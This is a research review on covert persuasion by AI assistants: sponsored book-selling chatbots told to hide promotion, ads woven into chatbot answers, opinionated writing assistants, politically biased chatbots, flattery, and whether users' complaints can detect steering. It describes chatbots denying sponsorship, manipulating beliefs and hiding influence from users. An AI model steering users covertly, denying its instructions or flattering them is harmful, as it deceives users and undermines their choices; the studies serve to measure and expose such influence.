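- When the researchers added measures of language, such as the length and confidence of each description, none of the tactics remained a clear predictor by itself. Length and flatness measure nearly the same thing, so the analysis has trouble telling them apart.

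The subtle sell gives some indirect support. There the models used all three tactics less, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by about 20 points. The difference in tactics accounts statistically for more than half of that fall. A company that wanted to keep its promotion hidden would therefore have to accept less influence. Even then, the share who chose a sponsored book was double the 20% expected by chance.

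The drop in flat descriptions is probably weak evidence of how the models interpret subtlety, because the researchers had told them to make all the descriptions similar in length, which made it hard to dismiss a book in six words.

### After the debriefing

Before they learned the purpose of the study, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real interest in the sponsored books, because people who had merely given in to pressure should have been quick to take the money.

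That reading is reasonable, but the test would only have detected large differences. Nearly two thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book worth several times as much, so most of them can't have cared much about any of the books.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three selling conditions and by 3 points in the neutral chat. On the search page it fell by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

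The five-point change is small partly because only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the hard sell, about 152 people had kept theirs. After learning how the model had sold it to them, 26 of them, or roughly one in six, took the dollar instead, and the rest stood by their choice. Five people switched from the dollar to the book.

People in the labelled condition reacted as strongly as the others, even though they had known about the sponsorship from the start. This suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that the labels hadn't conveyed. They may have realized that the descriptions themselves were part of the promotion. They may also have disliked hearing that they had taken part in a study of manipulation.

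A company that monitored only user satisfaction would not have detected that the model was steering people on a sponsor's behalf. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their experience 4.16 on average in both the hard sell and the neutral chat, compared with 3.85 for the search page. Participants in every condition were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

### What the bookshop leaves open

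Every condition included promotion. Even the search page and the neutral chat put sponsored books first, so the 11% who reported bias there were not strictly wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would report bias in an assistant that promoted nothing. That false-alarm rate is needed to measure how well people tell steering from ordinary advice.

The choice also involved little money and was a matter of taste. A reader picking one of five unfamiliar novels has little reason to resist a suggestion, since no choice is wrong. Someone buying a laptop could check the model's claims about memory and battery life, and would lose more by choosing badly. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, which shoppers can normally do. For these reasons, 61% may be higher than the rate for expensive goods.

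Other features of the design could have made the measured effect smaller than it would be in practice. A real advertiser would promote the book that best fits each reader, while the experiment promoted one at random. Each person also used the assistant only once. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for months may trust it more, or may have had time to notice a pattern.

The recruitment and the questioning could both have raised the detection rates. All the participants had agreed to take part in studies that might deceive them, so they had more reason than most shoppers to suspect a trick. They also answered a direct question about bias, which can lead people to suspect it.

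Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition. In the subtle sell condition, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 29% with DeepSeek v3.2 to 51% with Gemini 3 Pro. Some models may well be better than others at covert selling, but the experiment was too small to establish this. The researchers also told the models that users had agreed to be deceived, so the experiment did not test how readily the same models would deceive people without that assurance.

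### Ads in a general-purpose chatbot

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter has less reason to think about advertising than someone who visits a bookshop. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied the chatbot situation in *GenAI Advertising*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

Researchers built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about half an hour, participants used it to write, plan and organize things, such as a weekend away or a study timetable. Some used a version without ads. For the rest, the system inferred each user's age, interests and character from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and prompted the model to mention it "subtly and smoothly" with a link. These conversations contained about eight such mentions on average. In half of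 the versions with ads, a small blue "Sponsored" link appeared in the bottom right corner of each reply that contained an ad.

When the researchers asked whether the chatbot had mentioned any products or brands, between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads said yes. Fewer had thought of these mentions as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned two online learning companies, Coursera and LinkedIn, because they were popular and trustworthy. Another, who was writing a story, noticed the name Marvel and found it relevant. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot follow-up questions about the products it was promoting.

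A user can therefore see the product, remember its name, discuss it, and still not recognize an advertisement. In the terms of the Persuasion Knowledge Model, she has noticed the product but not the agent, the party trying to persuade her. She can easily explain the brand's appearance in another way, because chatbots learn from huge amounts of text that often mentions well-known brands.

People who used GPT-4o rated its answers as more credible, helpful, convincing and relevant with unlabelled ads than without ads. Some mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better researched. The ads didn't improve ratings of GPT-3.5's answers, perhaps because the older model inserted them more clumsily.

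The ratings are weak evidence, since each version had only about 30 users and the paper gives no significance tests for the comparison. Answers to the three questions on convincingness were also inconsistent with one another. Tang and colleagues got the opposite result when they had GPT-4o grade a smaller model's answers, with the version with ads getting lower marks in every category. Still, users didn't clearly find the answers with ads worse.

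Most participants criticized the ads only after the survey had turned to products and advertising, when they called the practice manipulative, intrusive or biased. They clearly had persuasion knowledge about chatbots and objected to such ads in principle, but most hadn't applied this knowledge while using one. Only 35% of all participants thought they could tell if a chatbot had instructions to advertise to them.

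The people who did recognize the ads often relied on their experience with chatbots. One found the ads obvious because "most LLMs do not do that". Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, which carried no ads in 2024, so a product link looked out of place to anyone who knew it well. That clue will become less useful if such links become common. Tang and colleagues also inserted an ad whenever the topic allowed it. A company that inserted one once a week would give its users far fewer chances to notice.

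Other research on shopping is harder to compare with these two studies. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including one in which Werner and coauthors reported that participants were steered without noticing, but describe these experiments as limited to choices between two options or to narrow laboratory settings.

### Labels inside an answer

About 60 people in Tang and colleagues' experiment used the version with the "Sponsored" link. Roughly half didn't notice the link, and only four clicked on it (three, according to the paper's summary). Clicking opened a window with the product's name and the profile the system had built of the user. One of the few who looked at the profile found it "creepy".

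Users of GPT-4o gave lower ratings on every scale when the ads were labelled than when they were not, and some said they felt tricked once they saw the label. However, half the group was unaware of the label, so it mostly informed people who happened to look in the corner where it appeared.

Far more people, about 18, asked the chatbot itself about the advertising or told it to stop. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a company whose name kept coming up. This is natural in a conversation, and it may give chatbots an advantage over newspapers, since a reader can't ask an article who paid for it.

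Whether a chatbot admits to advertising depends on its instructions. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. In the bookshop experiment, the researchers told the models in the hard-sell and subtle-sell conditions not to reveal that any book was sponsored. A sponsor who wants to stay hidden can give the same instruction, so a chatbot's denial is poor evidence that its advice is independent.

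Tang and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight the parts of an answer that a sponsor has influenced. This would help with praise, which appears in particular sentences, but less with underselling, which in the bookshop affected the four books out of five that had no sponsor. A shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label beside the first book has no reason to doubt the lukewarm sentence about the third, although that sentence may be part of the same sales pitch. The label would have to cover the entire answer to mark the whole pitch.

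A chatbot's advertisement can also reach people outside the conversation. One participant asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job, and the chatbot added a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, a design program it was promoting. If she had sent the letter, the employer would have read an unlabeled advertisement as the applicant's own words, with no reason to suspect otherwise.

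Salvi and colleagues think labels are necessary but far from enough. They suggest that laws could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, and that independent auditors could inspect the instructions companies give their models. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers is a voluntary version of that separation. Although a user can easily check that an ad below an answer is labeled, she can't tell from her own conversation whether the answer would have been the same without advertisers.

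## Experiments with AI that influences opinions and behaviour

Shoppers know that shops want to sell them things, so they have some idea of what a sales pitch looks like even if they miss a particular one. A woman who asks an AI assistant whether her city should ban cars from the centre may not know what persuasion would look like, because nothing is for sale, there is no label to look for, and a slanted answer can look just like a correct one.

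She could fail to notice any of these things:

- The speaker is an AI.
- It leans towards one side.
- It is trying to persuade her.

Someone discussing a proposed ban with a chatbot may know that it is a chatbot and still not notice that its answers favour the ban. This slant can also be accidental, a result of the text the model was trained on. In that case, the user would be right to believe that nobody is trying to persuade them, but their opinion may still shift.

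### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to explain why social media is good when helping half of these people, and why it is bad when helping the other half.

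Participants could ignore the suggestions, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without any. Even so, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Each effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, but came from a task that took about six minutes.

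The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable" and whether the assistant had inspired or changed the participant's argument.

| | Assistant shared the participant's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had affected their argument | 34% | about 20% |

People were three times as likely to object to the suggestions when they disagreed with them. Someone who already likes social media can read several arguments in its favour without noticing anything odd. If this holds generally, people will find it hardest to notice bias in an assistant that agrees with them.

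These percentages measure awareness only roughly. A participant who saw that the suggestions were one-sided but still thought them reasonable had no way to say so. Some participants may also have seen fairly mixed suggestions, because only 62% of the model's completions of half-written sentences supported the intended side. The control group had no assistant, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

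Jakesch and colleagues didn't report whether people who noticed the AI's lean were influenced less, and this can't be determined from the percentages. Survey answers shifted by about 10 percentage points, and a larger share of people acknowledged some effect on their argument, so everyone who changed their mind could in theory have known they were influenced.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published a follow-up to this experiment in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes a second experiment that used GPT-4 and, unlike Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, measured attitudes beforehand. The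 assistant again shifted attitudes, and about three quarters of participants called its biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*.

The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, but The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports that this did not help. This is better evidence than a comparison between people who happened to notice the bias and people who didn't, since those groups may differ in many other ways. But hearing that an assistant is biased is a weak form of noticing, because the writer still doesn't know which arguments are missing.

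*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, offers a plausible explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. A writer can check every suggestion honestly, feel in full control, and still end up with a one-sided essay because the assistant never raised the counterarguments. The study is not strictly causal, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

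People may also knowingly accept how an assistant changes their writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers saw the writers as more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers made them aware of the changes.

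### Politically biased chatbots

Bias may be easier to notice in a conversation, because it comes from something more like another speaker. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. The participants knew it was an AI but not that it might be biased.

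In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They discussed their budget with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

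In the other task, participants asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage. Most used it like a search engine, and 81% of the opening messages asked what the subject was. The biased chatbots moved opinions in this task too, though not in every comparison, and sometimes moved them against the participant's own party.

Afterwards, 54% of the people with a biased chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. This is well above the 22% who reported bias after the hard sell in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but it may not mean that more people detected the bias. Fisher and colleagues counted two of the answers they offered as reporting bias and two as not reporting it, so people choosing at random would have reported bias half the time. With about 187 people in the biased groups, 54% is within the margin of error of 50%.

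How good 54% is depends on how many people called the neutral chatbot biased, which the researchers left out of their analysis. Two possible rates give very different values of d′:

If 20% did: d′ = z(0.54) − z(0.20) = 0.10 − (−0.84) ≈ 0.94

If 50% did: d′ = z(0.54) − z(0.50) = 0.10 − 0 ≈ 0.10

The first result would mean that people had some ability to recognize a biased chatbot, and the second would mean they had almost none. The neutral chatbot was an imperfect baseline because it unexpectedly moved participants from both parties towards the liberal side on the liberal topics, so some people who called it biased may have been right.

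The chatbot's bias swayed participants who recognized it about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution, with reason, that this analysis may have lacked statistical power. Within one party and one direction of bias, it compares roughly 25 people who noticed with 22 who didn't, so the researchers could expect to detect an effect only if noticing reduced the influence by about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A more blatantly biased chatbot could also have been both easier to notice and more persuasive, which would hide any protection that noticing gave.

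There was weak evidence that knowledge of AI helps people resist its influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less on the conservative topics, but few other comparisons showed a similar difference.

The conversations suggest why the bias was hard to see. Fisher and colleagues looked for known persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and repetition, and found no clear difference between the biased chatbots and the neutral one, so watching for these techniques would probably not have helped a user notice the bias. The chatbots differed in the topics they emphasized. The conservative one focused on safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on fairness and people who need support.

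### Knowing what a chatbot is for

People can fail to notice an AI when they expect a person. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. The researchers reported that no user had raised the possibility that an AI wrote the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so.

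Hardly anyone makes this mistake in a chat window, but avoiding it doesn't seem to protect people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) asked 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after.

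One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI generated" label before and throughout the conversation. For the third group, the researchers added that the chatbot had been instructed to change the participant's opinion and not to reveal this, and they quoted the instructions.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
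| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% of people said they had talked to one. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

Most participants probably also knew which side the chatbot was on, since they had heard about the campaign. The third group learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds and hide the attempt. Afterwards, they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, they argued back more in their heads, and their opinions had shifted half as much.

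The researchers chose at random who received this information, so the experiment provides much stronger evidence than Fisher and colleagues' comparison that understanding persuasive intent can reduce influence. Some of the reduction may reflect a change in what participants reported rather than in what they thought. A person who has just read that a chatbot is meant to raise her score may deliberately give a lower one, much as viewers in the product-placement experiments corrected their answers after seeing a label. The disclosure also revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

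This disclosure was also far fuller than chatbot users normally get, yet most people still didn't feel manipulated. Based on the published figures, when asked how much they agreed that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, the third group averaged about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint. The other two groups averaged about 2.6. Asking only about manipulation would therefore have missed much of the persuasion, even among people who had read the chatbot's instructions. Many of them may see a chatbot that offers facts and evidence as persuasive but not manipulative.

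In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface called DISARM, which, during the conversation, named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages and the aim they might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants without DISARM.

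In an earlier pilot with 12 people, the chatbot was often so blatant that participants recognized its intent, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. One pilot participant had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." A questionnaire might count that feeling as noticing the persuasion, but a person who has only the feeling has little to argue against until someone names the tactic.

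Every participant in the main experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the 78% figure doesn't show whether DISARM helps people distinguish bad advice from good, or whether its warnings would also make them distrust an honest chatbot.

Researchers could learn more by recording separately whether people notice persuasion in a message and whether they resist that same message. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment designed to do this. Participants flag any message that seems manipulative, and the researchers record whether participants go along with what the chatbot was steering them towards. At the end, participants rate how much manipulation there was overall.

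### Flattery and prying questions

An assistant can influence people without taking a side, for example by praising them so that they keep talking. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people recognize "dark patterns" in chatbots (manipulative or deceptive ways of steering a user, designed or not).

They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 over Zoom. Each person read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, and each scenario came with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. These are some of the results:

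| What the chatbot did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Recommended products nobody had asked about | 31 |
| Turned a role-play with an underage user sexual | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
| Gave a needlessly long answer | 19 |
| Flattered the user | 17 |
| Used a paywalled article without disclosing the source | 15 |

People noticed when a chatbot broke a rule they already believed in, such as not claiming false credentials. Sudden personal questions alarmed many of them, and one participant said the chatbot was snooping. Exaggerated praise made some suspicious because it came with no real explanation. Others mistook the same praise for ordinary politeness, or mistook long answers for thoroughness. Several focused on whether the chatbot had answered the question, and a few assumed it knew better than they did.

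Shi and colleagues report two conflicting recognition rates. By one count, participants recognized 310 of 374 cases (82.9%), but by the other, they recognized an average of about 7.5 of 11 scenarios each (68%). The lower rate is more plausible, because the higher one would require participants to have caught 168 of the 170 cases in the five scenarios not shown above, and the interviews describe people who missed some of them.

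Even 68% is probably far above what people would notice in their own conversations, because the interviewer had asked participants to look for manipulation and the neutral reply showed them what the chatbot could have said instead. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for giving up medication. One participant found this heart-warming until she compared it with the more cautious reply, which she would not have seen outside the study, and wondered whether the user was making a mistake. Many participants were also students of computing or design, who may be more alert to how chatbots work.

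Recognizing a dark pattern didn't always put people off. Of the 31 who recognized the product recommendations, only one preferred that reply to the neutral one. Of the 25 who recognized the flattery, eight preferred the flattering reply, though the 25 may include people who recognized it only after the interviewer explained it. One participant said the praise manipulated people, "just not in a bad way".

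### How far the advertising findings carry over

The interviews support the idea that people have a learned category for advertising but no equally clear one for flattery. Almost everyone noticed the product links, and almost none of those who did wanted them. But each tactic appeared in only one scenario, so with a clumsier compliment or a subtler product link, people could have noticed the flattery more often than the advertising.

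The finding on disclosure looks at first like a conflict with the research on advertising. Labels on sponsored content lowered liking for the brand only slightly, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. In standard units, however, the two results are close. The halving corresponds to a difference of d = 0.25 standard deviations, which converts to a correlation as follows:

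r = d ÷ √(d² + 4) = 0.25 ÷ √4.0625 ≈ 0.12

The average effect of advertising labels on brand attitude was also about 0.11. It seems smaller mainly because studies of labels seldom report how much the advertisement had influenced people in the first place. In both the pooled advertising studies and the chatbot experiment, classifying the message as an advertisement or the speaker as an AI changed opinions little, while understanding the purpose was associated with more resistance.

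The results on writing assistants are harder to reconcile with these findings, because a warning failed there. One possible reason is that a reader can dispute a chatbot's argument as someone else's, whereas a writer who accepts a suggestion makes it part of her own post and would have to argue against herself. The kind of warning may also matter, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly which position the chatbot would promote. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving users of both kinds of system the same full disclosure.

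### Long relationships with one assistant

All these experiments involved brief encounters. Fisher and colleagues' participants sent about five messages on average in each task, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr allowed at most six rounds of conversation. Shi and colleagues' participants judged conversations written for the study. Many people now ask the same assistant for advice week after week, and it's unclear whether they would notice covert persuasion more or less.

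People who use an AI assistant repeatedly might notice more, because a slant that is invisible in one answer could become visible over fifty. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants recognized invented references because ChatGPT had given them false ones before. But users can discover a false reference by following the link. A user whose assistant always stresses a policy's drawbacks gets no such correction, and may come to think those drawbacks are simply what the subject is about.

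Familiarity could also make flattery seem normal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even full disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. They cite experiments in which the effects of a single conversation lasted for weeks. If such small shifts add up, a user's views would move towards the assistant's. The assistant's bias would then be harder for the user to notice, since the people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment who already agreed with their assistant were the least likely to notice its bias.

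## Whether people's own reports can detect AI influence

If a regulator suspected that a shopping assistant was covertly promoting one company's mattresses, the cheapest way to check would be to ask its users whether the advice seemed biased.

There is a good case for using people's own reports to detect AI influence. Users know what they wanted before the conversation began, so they may notice when the assistant keeps returning to something else. Adding a question at the end of a chat costs almost nothing, and a regulator can use the answers without seeing the company's instructions to the model. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people who noticed the selling could usually name the books being promoted.

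Most people reported no bias even after the assistant gave them a hard sell, and some reported bias when it had described every book neutrally. These reports are useful only if people make them more often when an assistant is steering them than when it isn't, and the larger that difference, the more useful they are.

### Who uses people's reports

Several research groups now collect users' judgements of AI influence. *AI Watchdog* comes close to using people as detectors. The researchers script a manipulative tactic into certain messages and count how many of these messages participants flag. Because they wrote the manipulative messages, they know which flags are correct.

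*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising inside AI answers, asks people which of two versions of an advertisement "feels more trustworthy and less manipulative", which reads more smoothly, which is easier to notice, and which they would be more likely to click. Their answers show which advertisements they prefer, but not whether an advertisement changed anyone's mind.

Other researchers measure influence without relying on people to notice it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an aim hidden from the user, and measures its effect by the shift in the user's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the AI's messages and compared changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour with those in a control group.

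American law on deceptive advertising also deals largely with what a company shows and hides. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 FTC complaint about advertising that looked like an objective ranking but depended on payment. On that reasoning, a ranking can be deceptive even if no reader complains.

When people don't report noticing persuasion, that can even count against a company. FTC staff knew which items were ads when they tested labels on search ads and native advertising, so participants' failure to recognize the ads was evidence that the labels worked badly. It is much harder to infer from people's reports whether anyone was steering them.

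### What one report is worth

In the bookshop experiment, 59 of the 403 people who got the subtle sales pitch reported bias (14.6%), compared with 43 of the 403 in the neutral chat (10.7%), where the assistant put the sponsored book first but did not change its description.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. For a report of bias after the subtle sell, it is

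0.146 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 1.4

A ratio of 1 would mean that the report was worthless. To use the ratio, an investigator multiplies it by the odds she would have given before hearing the report. If one conversation in ten involves steering, those odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111:

0.111 × 1.36 ≈ 0.152, a probability of about 13%

The same result is easier to see as counts. The assistant steers the user in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and about 15 of those users report it while the other 85 don't. About 96 users in the remaining 900 conversations also report bias. The investigator therefore receives about 111 reports, of which about 15 come from users the assistant steered.

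The table applies the same calculation to other things she might learn about a user, again starting from a probability of 10%.

| What the user does | Subtle sell | Neutral chat | Likelihood ratio | Probability of steering afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports bias | 14.6% | 10.7% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Reports no bias | 85.4% | 89.3% | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Reports bias and names the sponsored book | about 9.5% | about 3.6% | about 2.6 | about 23% |
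| Chooses the sponsored book | 40.7% | 26.8% | 1.5 | 14% |

An investigator can learn almost nothing about AI influence from a user's silence. She can learn slightly less from a complaint than from the user's choice of book, even though the user may not have known that the choice was evidence.

A report that names the right book is more informative. The figures in that row are approximate because they are detection scores, which give partial credit to people who marked several books. But an investigator can use such a report only if she already suspects a particular product, because she has to check whether people named it.

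Reports are more informative when the selling is cruder. After the hard sell, 22.3% of people reported bias. At that rate, a report of bias would raise the probability that the AI was selling from 10% to 19%. A report naming the sponsored book would raise it to about 36%.

All these estimates are uncertain. With so few reports in each group, the likelihood ratio for the subtle sell could plausibly be between 0.95 and 2.0, so the probability after a report could be between 9.5% and 18%.

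The neutral chat is also an imperfect baseline, since it put sponsored books first. If only 5% of people reported bias in an assistant that promoted nothing, the likelihood ratio would be 2.9, and a report of bias would raise the probability that an assistant was promoting something to about 24%.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) used a cleaner baseline, a neutral AI agent. Participants discussed financial or emotional problems with either this agent or one of two manipulative agents, one of which also had instructions on psychological tactics. The researchers didn't ask whether the agent had ulterior motives, but some participants raised the possibility themselves.

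| Agent | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Manipulative | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The differences for emotional problems could be due to chance. For financial problems, nobody accused the neutral agent. Unprompted remarks may therefore be better evidence than answers to a direct question, because asking the question can itself make people suspicious.

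However, the groups were small. The percentages imply about 40 people in each, so even if 7% of all users would accuse a neutral agent, a group that size could by chance include no one who would. At that 7% rate, the likelihood ratios for financial problems would be about 2 and 4, which is stronger evidence than in the bookshop but still far from proof.

People also fail to mention most of the manipulation when they aren't asked about it. At least 71% of the people who discussed money with a manipulative agent did not mention a hidden motive. Between 79% and 87% of them called the agent helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who talked to the neutral agent. For emotional problems, people found the first manipulative agent about as helpful as the neutral one (86% and 87%).

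### Adding up many reports

People's reports of bias are weak evidence individually but can be useful in large numbers. Per 1,000 bookshop conversations of each kind, the neutral chat would produce about 107 reports of bias and the subtle sell about 146. Nobody could tell which of the 146 reports were correct, but the higher total would suggest that something was wrong.

To be sure that the assistant caused the difference, researchers would have to assign people to the two versions at random. Otherwise one version might attract more suspicious users, or a newspaper article about AI advertising might prompt complaints about both. For shares p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

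n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For reports of bias, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.096 + 0.125) ÷ 0.0397² ≈ 1,100 people in each group

Salvi and colleagues had 403 people in each group, which gave them only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of this size. It is unsurprising, then, that they found no significant difference in how many people reported bias.

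Researchers would need far fewer people for other measures. They would need about 250 per group for the detection score, which accounts for the books people named, and about 180 to compare how many people chose the sponsored book.

These numbers apply only if the assistant steers everyone in one of the groups. A real assistant might steer only some conversations. If it steered one in ten, the share of users reporting bias would rise from 10.7% to about 11.1%, and researchers would need nearly 100,000 people per group to detect the change. Comparing users' choices would require about 16,000 per group. A company with millions of users could run either comparison, but it has the least reason to do so. An outside researcher usually can't assign a company's customers to different versions of its product.

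### Whether users could get better at noticing

People may learn to recognize steering as they gain experience with AI assistants. Salvi and colleagues think shoppers could detect it more often as they become more aware of AI persuasion, but each of their participants used the assistant only once. The best long-run comparison is with sponsored news articles, where several years of exposure barely changed how often readers recognized them. In one experiment, training helped people recognize advertising targeted at their personality, but they knew what to look for.

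After the labelled hard sell, 39.9% of people reported bias, which gives a rough idea of how often more alert users might notice steering. If ordinary users noticed unlabelled steering that often, and still reported bias in only 10.7% of other conversations, a report would raise the probability of steering from 10% to 29%.

If users only became more suspicious in general, their reports would be no more informative. For example, if 40% reported bias when the assistant steered them and 30% when it didn't, the investigator would get far more reports, but each one would still raise the probability to only about 13%.

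### What a company gives up by hiding

A company that wants fewer complaints can instruct its model to be subtle, but in the bookshop experiment this also made the model less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chat, the hard sell increased the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points, and the subtle sell increased it by about 14. The detection score rose by about 14 points with the hard sell and 6 with the subtle one.

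Both effects therefore fell by about 60%. This suggests that the subtle selling was harder to notice mainly because there was less of it, not because the models had learned to persuade just as well without being noticed. If that holds more widely, the threat of complaints would restrain companies even though individual complaints are unreliable.

The evidence for this comes from only one instruction in one shop. The researchers told the models to be subtle but did not train them over many conversations to sell as much as possible while avoiding suspicion. A model trained that way might find tactics that reduce complaints without reducing sales.

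### Choosing systems that attract few complaints

Suppose a company tests several versions of its assistant and releases the one that users complain about least. This would rule out the most heavy-handed versions, which is good for users. But a version can attract few complaints either because it influences people less or because it hides its influence better, and the complaint rate doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

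In the bookshop, people reported bias most often when the hard sell was labelled, although that version was the most honest and no more persuasive than the same pitch without labels. A company could have nearly halved the reports by removing the labels and the warning.

Complaints may also depend on whether people agree with what they hear. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment on writing assistants, people were three times as likely to object to one-sided suggestions when they disagreed with them. A company that chose the assistant that drew the fewest complaints might therefore end up with one that slants its answers towards whatever each user already believes.

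If developers trained models on preferences like those in *LLMAdBench*, people could prefer an advertisement because it is fairer, or because it blends into the answer so smoothly that they don't think of it as manipulation. The benchmark's separate question about visibility could help developers notice the second case, since a lower manipulation rating would be suspect if people also found the advertisement harder to see.

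The bookshop experiment shows that complaint rates can penalize disclosure. Selecting models for few complaints would presumably produce better-hidden influence, but this is still a prediction, because none of these experiments selected models that way and then measured how much they influenced people.

### Comparing choices instead

A randomized comparison avoids these problems because people don't have to notice the influence. Researchers assign some people to an assistant that may be steering them and others to a version without the steering, then compare what the two groups choose or believe.

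In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the control group read fixed information cards instead of talking to an AI, so a difference between that group and the others could come from manipulation or from having a conversation at all. The study also compared two kinds of steering. Both gave the model a covert goal, but only one also instructed it to use particular manipulative cues.

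Salvi and colleagues had one group hold a neutral chat, so they could separate the effect of the selling from the effect of the conversation. They also picked the sponsored books at random, so a rise in sponsored choices could not be due to the assistant recommending better books. Outside an experiment, a company might be paid to promote a product that is the best choice, and its customers would buy more of it for good reasons.

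This kind of comparison also works when the buyer is an AI agent and the user never sees the sales page. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in online stores whose interests conflict with the user's. When the store had no features that promoted its interests over the user's, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, made the best purchase every time. With sponsored placement, it did so 63.3% of the time. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts.

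The stores didn't need to lie. They based discounts on real catalogue prices, highlighted accurate features, and showed the full price before purchase. A user whose agent bought the wrong kettle would have little to report, since she might never learn that a better one was listed on the next line.

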